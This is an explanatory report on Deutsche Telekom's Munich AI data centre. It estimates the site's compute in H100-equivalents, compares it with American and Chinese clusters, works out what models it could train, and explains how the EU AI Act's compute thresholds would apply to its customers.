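# Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, European compute capacity and AI governance

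## The Munich facility and its real computing power

The Industrial AI Cloud is an AI data centre in Munich. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, opened it in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 processors from the American chip designer Nvidia, and rents their capacity to companies, research institutions and public bodies. Telekom counts the site among Europe's largest of its kind, and German politicians have cited it as a sign that the country can catch up in AI. It is less clear whether 10,000 processors can change Europe's position. When Telekom publicised the number in November 2025, The Decoder's article *10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs set to increase Germany's AI capacity* compared it with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company alone would have "well over one million GPUs" online by the end of that year.

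A GPU, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Developers use GPUs for training, which adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until its output fits the training data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Computing capacity for either purpose is called compute. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOPS 10^15 and an exaFLOPS 10^18.

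A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI training can use 16 or fewer, and a modern AI chip works many times faster at 16 bits than at 64. Chip models also differ widely, so analysts convert whole sites into H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the peak performance of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a GPU introduced in 2022.

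### From announcement to "sold out"

Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the project in June 2025. They promised European manufacturers 10,000 GPUs in Germany by 2026 and presented the plan as a step towards an AI gigafactory, one of the far larger data centres that the EU wants to support. By the launch event in November 2025, the project was separate from the gigafactory plan. Deutsche Telekom's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* described a one-billion-euro partnership proceeding independently of the EU programme, and its *For a sovereign Germany* called the project a "purely private-sector initiative". Neither announcement gave a breakdown of the billion euros. According to Kiara (2026), in *Start-up*, part of the money is a loan of up to €117 million that one partner, the German company Polarise, took from the financial group Macquarie to fit out the site.

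The builders did not start from an empty field. They gutted a former data centre of the bank Hypovereinsbank, which lies underground in the Tucherpark district beside the Eisbach, a stream that now supplies the cooling water. That helps to explain how Telekom could open about six months after work began. Deutsche Telekom, in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, reported in February 2026 that existing customers already took up more than a third of capacity. (The company's term "AI factory" invites confusion with the EU's AI factories, publicly funded sites attached to supercomputers. Munich is not one of them.)

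heise online reported in *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* that the four computer rooms were far from finished that day and that the figure of about 10,000 GPUs described the final configuration. So it is unclear whether "over a third" referred to the chips then running or the chips planned.

*Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), a stock-market report, put occupancy, the share of capacity that customers have booked or are using, at over 60 percent by early September. On 9 November, Ferri Abolhassan, who sits on Telekom's board and runs its subsidiary T-Systems, told a press conference "we are sold out". According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, the fullest account of the event, he also said that customers mainly wanted the Blackwell chips, while the other class of cards was harder to sell and needed more explaining. The September figure may have covered chips in use and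 the November statement signed contracts, or "sold out" may have applied mainly to the Blackwell chips. Telekom has published no figures by chip type that would settle the question. In either case, the facility found paying customers within nine months.

### Who supplies what, and who rents it

Nvidia supplies the GPUs and much of their software. According to Polarise (2025), the company handles the specialised infrastructure, from the high-density power supply down to the rack. T-Systems runs the infrastructure and the cloud platform, and Telekom also handles sales and security. SAP adds its business platform and applications, chiefly for public authorities and companies that want a finished product. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced in November 2026 that the site would also use processors from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden.

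The customers' work is mostly industrial:

- Siemens has brought its simulation software to the site and sells access to it as a service, so that carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW can test digital twins (detailed computer models of a product or plant) before they build anything.
- Agile Robots, a Munich company, trains the AI model that controls its robots there.
- PhysicsX uses the site for engineering simulations that shorten the development of products and parts.
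- Daimler Truck tests new vehicle functions. Abolhassan said that a test which used to take seven days now takes less than one.
- Perplexity, an American AI search company, signed up to run inference inside Germany for German users.

Bernhard also lists Currenta, Wandelbots, Noxtua and the developers of the German language model SOOFI among the users. The facility clearly benefits an engineer at Daimler Truck however it compares with other data centres, but a claim about Europe's position depends on that comparison, which requires measuring the chips' computing power.

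### Counting in H100s

The most generous assumption is that all 10,000 GPUs are B200s, the data-centre chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and an H100 at about 0.99. Both figures exclude sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed but that few training runs can use. One B200 therefore equals about 2.3 H100s, and 10,000 B200s equal about 23,000 H100s.

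That is an upper bound, because not all of the site's GPUs are B200s. Telekom has named two product lines in every announcement since June 2025, DGX B200 systems and RTX PRO servers, and T-Systems (2025) identified the latter as RTX PRO 6000 machines. The RTX PRO 6000 is also a Blackwell chip, so Telekom can truthfully include it in its count of 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. But its design derives from graphics cards and suits simulation, rendering and smaller models. At 16-bit precision, it runs at about half the speed of an H100.

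Telekom has not disclosed how the 10,000 GPUs divide between B200s and RTX PROs. Its figure of more than a thousand servers doesn't help, because a DGX B200 holds eight GPUs and an RTX PRO server can too. Electricity is a better clue. Nvidia puts the maximum draw of a DGX B200 at roughly 14 kilowatts, so the 1,250 needed for 10,000 B200s could draw about 17.5 megawatts before cooling. Data Center Map's directory entry *Polarise AI Hub MUC*, a relatively weak source, lists the site at 15 megawatts, and heise online estimated 15 to 20 for supply and cooling together. An even split would fit comfortably within these figures, while an all-B200 site would barely fit, if at all.

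The EU has meanwhile produced a conversion table of its own. It appears in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), which the EU's supercomputing body issued to choose the operators of the gigafactories. There a B200 counts as 3.20 H100s and an RTX 6000 Blackwell as 0.68. Both scores are well above the 16-bit ratios, and the reason lies in the formula. For each precision p, the formula combines the chip's arithmetic speed C with its memory bandwidth BW:

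P[p] = 1 / ( 1/(I[p] × BW/f) + 1/C[p] )

Here I[p] is a fixed number of operations per byte fetched from memory, and f is a constant, 0.001. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory therefore scores lower than its arithmetic speed alone would suggest. The score is a weighted sum over the precisions: 5 percent for 32-bit, 35 percent for 16-bit, 37.5 percent for 8-bit and 22.5 percent for 4-bit. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it scores zero on that part, while Blackwell chips score highly. Without the 4-bit terms, Nvidia's specifications give the B200 a score of about 2.3, almost exactly the 16-bit ratio.

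Whether to use the 2.3 or 3.2 ratio depends on the kind of work. Four-bit arithmetic is useful mainly for inference, so 2.3 is the safer guide for training large models, which is the most disputed part of the argument about Europe's position.

| Assumed mix of the 10,000 GPUs | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents by the EU tender's index |
|---|---|---|
| All B200 | about 23,000 | 32,000 |
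| Half B200, half RTX PRO | about 14,000 | about 19,000 |
| A quarter B200, the rest RTX PRO | about 9,500 | about 13,000 |

Nobody outside the project can say which row is right. The even split is an assumption, but it agrees with the power figures and gives a reasonable lower scenario of about 14,000 H100-equivalents, with 23,000 as the ceiling. Including the RTX cards in the total is generous, since a developer training one large model would probably use only the B200s.

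### What the November expansion doubles

To meet the demand, Telekom will spend just under €250 million to expand the site to 20 megawatts and add Nvidia's newer B300 chips. This will double the number of specialized processors, according to *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Telekom did not give a chip count or delivery date.

If "doubles" meant 10,000 more GPUs, the new ones would cost about €25,000 each, including supporting infrastructure, compared with about €100,000 each in the first stage. Part of the gap is expected, because the first stage's cost included a gutted building and 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and a €1 billion "partnership" may cover more than hardware. A fourfold difference is still hard to explain, particularly since the new GPUs are all top-class chips, unlike many of the old ones.

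The electricity figures are also inconsistent. Ten thousand B300s in the usual type of server would draw up to about 17.5 megawatts. If the site grows *to* 20 megawatts, as Bernhard and dpa report, that leaves 2.5 megawatts for the 10,000 GPUs already there and all the cooling. The figures are consistent only if the site grows *by* 20 megawatts, as Schilling (2026) put it in the headline of *NVIDIA B300*, but growth to 20 megawatts fits the price better.

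The doubling more likely refers to the data-centre chips alone, without the RTX cards. Abolhassan's remark about the two classes supports this reading because he set the "Blackwell chips" apart from the other cards, although Telekom's own releases count the RTX PRO cards as Blackwell GPUs too. In the even-split scenario, the site would add 5,000 B300s to its 5,000 B200s. Even this would be a tight fit for 20 megawatts, so the first stage may have held somewhat fewer than 5,000 B200s. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 16 bits (the EU tender's index puts it slightly lower, at 3.02), so the site would rise from about 14,000 H100-equivalents to about 25,000. All this is inference from price and power, and a chip count from Telekom could overturn it.

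Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said that the expansion fills the Tucherpark site and that a third step is being planned. Abolhassan claimed that enough customers were interested to fill "six to seven more floors". He said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone who offered them wanted to know whether Telekom could keep the machines busy.

### The advertised 0.5 exaFLOPS

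Telekom says the site delivers up to 0.5 exaFLOPS, which cannot be a 16-bit figure. At 16 bits, 10,000 B200s would deliver about 22 exaFLOPS and 10,000 RTX PRO cards about 5, so any mix of 10,000 would far exceed 0.5.

The stated figure is probably for 64-bit arithmetic, the convention for ranking scientific supercomputers. A B200 delivers about 40 teraFLOPS at that precision, so 10,000 would reach 0.4 exaFLOPS. That is already below the stated figure, and the real total must be lower still because RTX PRO cards contribute almost nothing at 64 bits. But 32-bit arithmetic would give at least 0.75 exaFLOPS, which is too high by a larger margin. Telekom has not stated the precision, so the 64-bit reading remains a guess.

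If the higher estimate is right, Deutsche Telekom has understated the machine's computing power for AI by a factor of ten or more. The company's published figure of 0.5 exaFLOPS also does not support its claim that all 450 million EU citizens could use a chatbot at the same time. Divided among 450 million people, 0.5 exaFLOPS is about 1.1 billion operations per second each. A small language model with 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) needs about 20 billion operations for every word fragment it produces, so each citizen would wait about 18 seconds per fragment. With 22 exaFLOPS and perfectly efficient chips, the same model could give everyone two or three fragments per second. The claim therefore holds only for small models under ideal conditions, and only at a computing speed that Telekom did not advertise.

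### Fifty percent more than what?

The best-known claim about the site is that it raises Germany's AI computing power by about 50 percent. The Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, repeated it at the opening and called it a "quantum leap", according to Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud*. The wording varies between sources, which changes what the figure means. Telekom's November 2025 announcement referred to AI computing power in Germany without qualification. T-Systems, in *Industrial AI Cloud*, refers to "available" capacity, and heise online understood Telekom to mean capacity that customers could book.

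If Munich's 14,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents are a 50 percent increase, Germany had 28,000 to 46,000 beforehand. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking puts JUPITER, the publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, at around 24,000. If the baseline includes JUPITER, only 4,000 to 22,000 remain for every other university machine, commercial cloud and company cluster in the country, and the lower end of that range is hard to believe. The word "book" suggests that the baseline leaves JUPITER out, since researchers apply for time on it and it is not an ordinary rental service. In that case, the claim describes only the commercial market. Adding JUPITER to the baseline reduces Munich's increase to between 27 and 33 percent, and counting the clusters that companies keep for themselves would reduce it further.

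The 50 percent figure may also have a simpler origin. According to heise online, Munich's 0.5 exaFLOPS is half of what Germany already had, which implies a baseline of one exaFLOPS. JUPITER, in Jülich, runs at about that speed by itself in 64-bit arithmetic, so the figure may simply compare Munich with JUPITER at a precision that matters little for AI. This is also conjecture, because Telekom's announcements name no baseline. At 16 bits, the same comparison is more favorable to Telekom, with 14,000 to 23,000 for Munich against 24,000 for JUPITER, or roughly 60 to 95 percent.

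## Comparison with American and Chinese clusters, and what Munich could train

Munich's 14,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents are a large addition by German standards, but the biggest American sites have 33 to 64 times the upper figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, publishes estimates for 99 large data centres. In its late November 2026 ranking, the five with the most computing capacity are all in the United States.

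| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware | Munich's upper bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 2.3% |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 2.8% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 3.0% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 3.0% |
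| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Deutsche Telekom | 14,000 to 23,000 | 15 to 20 MW, cooling included | |

These figures change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Abilene had 764,000 H100-equivalents on 28 October. Munich's upper bound was 3 percent of that. Four days later Abilene had 1,019,000, because another 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips had come into operation. The increase was eleven times the capacity of the Munich site.

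### How Epoch AI estimates the figures

Most owners do not publish the size of their sites, so Epoch's analysts estimate it from the cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. They count chillers and cooling towers on satellite images and work out how much heat the equipment could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could draw. They check the result against permits and company statements. When they know the number and type of chips, they get a more reliable estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the server power needed per chip. They then multiply the total power by the chips' computing performance per watt to estimate computing capacity.

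This method worked well for Colossus 2. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors drawing some 210 megawatts. For *Huawei Horinger* (2026), on a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's analysts also looked for moving fan blades and cars parked outside a building.

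The remaining error is considerable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking, dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. But if Colossus 2 were 1.4 times smaller than the table states, Munich's share would only rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

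Epoch counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, according to its technical notes (reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*), while the Munich range uses 16-bit precision. The B200's performance relative to the H100 is almost the same at both precisions, so the comparison holds.

### A fixed site against a moving record

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the capacity of a site that stays the same size falls by 70 percent a year relative to the record. Munich's decline relative to the largest site fits this trend. When Munich opened in February 2026, the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and the upper bound on Munich's capacity was 5 percent of that. By late November, the upper bound was 1.6 percent of the largest site's capacity.

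Another year of the same trend would bring it to about 0.5 percent. Building plans suggest a somewhat slower decline. Epoch's June list projected that a site in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, but in October Epoch cut its projection for the finished site to under 2.3 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million around the start of 2028. Without expansion, Munich would have between 0.6 and 1 percent of the computing power of either site.

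Telekom's planned expansion, from perhaps 14,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, would offset only about six months of growth at the frontier.

Telekom also could not keep up by swapping old chips for new ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt, but these rates imply that efficiency doubles only about every two years. A site with a fixed electricity supply could increase its computing capacity no faster than that, even if its owner replaced the chips constantly.

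### China's largest known sites

The gap with China is much smaller but much harder to measure. The largest Chinese site among Epoch AI's estimates is a campus in Inner Mongolia run by the data-centre company VNET. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts, about a twelfth of Colossus 2 and five times Munich's upper bound. Epoch projects 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. It names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the user but marks this as speculative. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026) reports an order for about 500 megawatts, citing unnamed people, which makes the link plausible.

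Horinger, which Huawei owns and fills with its own Ascend chips, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates for other Chinese sites have changed sharply, because analysts can see a site's cooling equipment in satellite images but have to guess which chips it uses. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000, while its power estimate barely changed. The June list gave Alibaba's Zhangbei site 130,000, but a month later Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) put it at 32,000, assuming that it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to meet American export rules. If the lower figure is right, Zhangbei, one of Alibaba's main AI sites, uses 169 megawatts to deliver less than one and a half times the upper bound for Munich's computing power.

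Much of the Chinese shortfall comes from domestic chips. The VNET campus needs about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The software for Chinese chips is also weaker. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

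Chinese technology companies increasingly have to use Nvidia hardware abroad, because Beijing has told them to limit it to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. How much computing capacity they rent there is unknown. Epoch's June list included a Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of the VNET campus, but no user was listed.

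A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Counting only the sites inside China therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers have had.

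### How far less compute can go

Chinese laboratories have nevertheless produced strong models, which is the best argument against judging Munich by its size alone. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but level with China in AI models.

Chinese models trail the leading American ones on some tasks. In July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts,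 and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about 20. The gap in July was therefore real, but far smaller than one might expect from a twelvefold difference in site size.

The implications for Munich depend on how much compute the Chinese models took, which their developers seldom disclose. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* identified Zhipu as the only notable laboratory to document training on Huawei's chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines the plausibility of that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those accelerators match Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Epoch counts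 as about 0.75 of an H100, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, less than twice Munich's upper bound.

Two things weaken the analogy. First, Chinese laboratories may have saved compute by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one that someone must already have built. Second, a successful final training run doesn't show what experiments were needed to reach it.

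### From cluster size to training compute

How large a model Munich could train is a matter of simple arithmetic. The training compute available is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the hardware efficiency (the share of peak speed that a real run achieves), times the duration. With 10,000 B200s and an efficiency of 40 percent:

10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that speed, the site needs about 13 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In 100 days it reaches nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If only half of the GPUs are B200s and the run uses only those, the 100-day total falls to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

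The same calculation for Abilene gives 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at its October capacity and 3.5 × 10^27 at its November capacity. Munich would need about twelve years to do the work Abilene could do in 100 days.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much compute their newest models took, so the comparison with frontier training runs relies on trends. In its November 2025 post *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The leading site in mid-2024 had 100,000. If growth between those two points is steady, the trend passes one million around the end of 2026, or about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP over 100 days. This rough estimate is probably high, since it assumes that a single run filled the largest site of 2024. Munich is still far below the trend at any recent date. Even the 100,000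 H100-equivalents of 2024 could have done over four times as much computation in 100 days as Munich's upper bound.

The calculation also assumes that one developer gets the whole site. Telekom says the site is sold out, so giving one customer every B200 for 100 days would mean displacing Siemens, Daimler Truck and the other customers. Chips must constantly exchange results during training, so a run across 10,000 of them needs a fast network that links them all, and Telekom has not said whether Munich has one.

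Developers also need compute for work besides the main training run. They try out data mixtures and designs on smaller models first, and some large runs fail. After the main run, called pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can take a great deal of compute, because the model has to generate all those attempts. The finished model then needs chips for inference. American sites face the same demands, and Epoch warns that a whole data centre need not serve a single run. But the American developers can spread the work across more than one site. Epoch lists OpenAI as a user of both Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, and Anthropic as a user of New Carlisle and Colossus 2.

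### SOOFI, the model trained in Munich

SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), a consortium of German research institutes and companies, has tested these assumptions. The German AI Association coordinates the consortium, and the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funds it. Leibniz University Hannover awarded Telekom the computing contract, which Deutsche Telekom (2025) valued at tens of millions of euros. The stated aim was to train a European language model with around 100 billion parameters to replace the 7-billion-parameter Teuken. T-Systems set aside about 130 DGX B200 systems, or a little over 1,000 GPUs, for the project from March 2026.

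The first result, Soofi S, is smaller. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into small "experts" and sends each token, or word fragment, through only a few of them. Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters but activates 3.2 billion per token. The team took the design unchanged from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, partly because existing software runs it efficiently and partly because any difference from Nvidia's model would then reflect the German-heavy training data.

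The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, since each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four when the training corrects it. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Soofi S processed 26.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.2 × 10^9 × 26.7 × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a twentieth of 10^25. The run lasted from 24 March to 13 May and used about 253,000 GPU-hours. Munich's 10,000 GPUs, if they were B200s, could supply that in about 25 hours. Abilene could supply the equivalent in roughly half an hour.

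The GPU-hours can also be used to check the 40 percent efficiency assumed above. A B200 running at peak speed for 253,000 hours would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so Soofi S's training run was around 25 percent efficient. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the formula omits some of the model's calculations. Mixture-of-experts models also lose time moving tokens between experts, so a conventional (dense) model might train more efficiently. But if 25 percent is typical for Munich, its 100-day total falls from nearly 8 × 10^25 to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.4 × 10^25 with half the GPUs.

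The run also used only part of the project's allocation. The project never used more than 512 GPUs at once. That many GPUs could have provided over 600,000 GPU-hours in the 50 days, but the run used less than half of that. Smaller allocations at the start or pauses between stages would explain the difference.

The model performs well for its size. Droste and colleagues compared it with 15 other open models. It had the highest overall English and German scores among the fully open ones, whose developers publish data and code as well as parameters, and it matched dense models of 14 to 27 billion parameters. But The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that it recalls facts poorly and scored 56 in German competition mathematics, against 76.5 for a similar-sized model from Alibaba.

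Outside readers of the published training data then found that it contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test on which the team had reported results. The consortium removed GPQA from the evaluation and recalculated the scores for all the models, and the ranking stayed the same. Customers of a developer that doesn't publish its training data could not have found this error.

Critics also called the model overtrained. A well-known rule from Google DeepMind is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Soofi S was trained on over 800, or over 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule does not apply to mixture-of-experts models. The rule is also meant for getting the best model from a fixed training budget, but a company that will run a model for years may pay for extra training to get a small one that is cheap to use.

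The 100-billion-parameter goal would require more compute. Training a dense model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which SOOFI's allocation of about 1,000 GPUs could deliver in 74 days at 40 percent efficiency or 119 days at 25 percent. Training it on as many tokens as Soofi S would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and at least 200 days. A mixture-of-experts design would need far less compute and time. The Decoder reported in July that a larger model, Soofi L, was already in training.

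### What European developers can do with it

SOOFI shows that a European team can pretrain a competitive medium-sized model in Munich within two months, using about a twentieth of the site. The site could handle a much larger training run. A mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37 days even with 5,000 B200s at 25 percent efficiency. Munich could therefore physically pretrain one large model, if a customer could rent all its B200s and pay for the trial runs beforehand.

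Most companies need far less compute. Fine-tuning uses additional data to adapt a finished model to a narrower job. Fine-tuning a dense model of 32 billion parameters on a billion tokens of company documents takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or seven to eight hours on one DGX B200 server at 40 percent efficiency. DFKI's *Soofi Trainer* describes a tool that lets small and medium-sized firms train models for specific tasks on their own data. The RTX cards add little training compute but are useful for robotics and engineering simulation.

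Inference may be Munich's most important use. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so two DGX B200 servers can hold it and still have memory left for users' requests. Munich can therefore run models that it would struggle to train. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference among the kinds of sovereignty that middle powers can achieve. As a practical reason to want it, they cite an American export directive that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026, so that customers in allied countries lost access without warning. A model downloaded to a server in Munich would have kept running.

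The Munich site cannot support a developer that wants to match the leading American companies with each new model. Such a developer needs compute for its next pretraining run while it also runs reinforcement learning, experiments and services for paying users, and pretraining runs keep getting larger. Munich could host one part of that work at a time, at a scale that the largest American sites had passed by 2024.

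## What the EU AI Act's compute thresholds mean for Munich

The Munich site cannot match the leading American sites, but a developer who rented the whole site could train a model that exceeds the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold in about 13 days. Part of the Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. For these models, training compute largely determines how closely the EU supervises the developer.

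### Two thresholds and a fraction

The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rather than from the Act itself. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one built only to simulate physical systems. The
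 second exception matters in Munich, where PhysicsX and Siemens sell engineering simulation.

Article 51 of the Act sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run starts.

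Under Article 52, the developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still has risks to manage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. For models that power AI agents, it says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

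Article 55 sets out the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original was a systemic-risk model, in which case the Article 55 duties apply too.

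The European Commission counts pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples, towards the 10^25 threshold. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a stronger model from which the developer distils. It counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Blackwell chips work about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so an 8-bit run across the whole Munich site could reach the threshold in about a week.

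### What three Munich customers would owe

A manufacturer that fine-tunes an open 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Even the lowest fallback limit, a third of 10^23, is about 170 times higher. If the manufacturer started from Soofi S, it would need about nine trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold. The manufacturer therefore has no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models.

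The finished product can still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules apply to AI embedded in regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026.

SOOFI has more obligations because its model, Soofi S, counts as general-purpose at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, though this is far below the systemic-risk threshold. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, which here would be the German AI Association. The provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts it from most of the technical documentation if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free.

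A larger SOOFI model could lose that exemption. The planned 100-billion-parameter model would fall under the systemic-risk rules, even if it were open-source, if it were dense and trained on as many tokens as Soofi S. It would stay below the threshold if it were trained on ten trillion tokens or used a mixture-of-experts design.

The third customer, a developer that books the whole site for 30 days, would probably cross the threshold. The result depends on how many B200s Munich really has and how efficiently they run:

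| B200s in the run | FLOP at 40% efficiency | FLOP at 25% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 |

In three of the four cases, the developer would have to notify the Commission before training began and meet all the Article 55 duties. In the fourth, it would have to keep counting its compute, since later reinforcement learning could push the total over the threshold. The developer could show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Parliament's researchers point out that only formal technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

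The developer would also have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far it exceeds the threshold. A run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a hundredth of what Abilene could do in 100 days. But benchmark scores also count, and a model distilled from a stronger one might score too well for its developer to rebut the presumption.

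### An old number

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Munich facility could now supply about as much compute as GPT-4's training used in a month.

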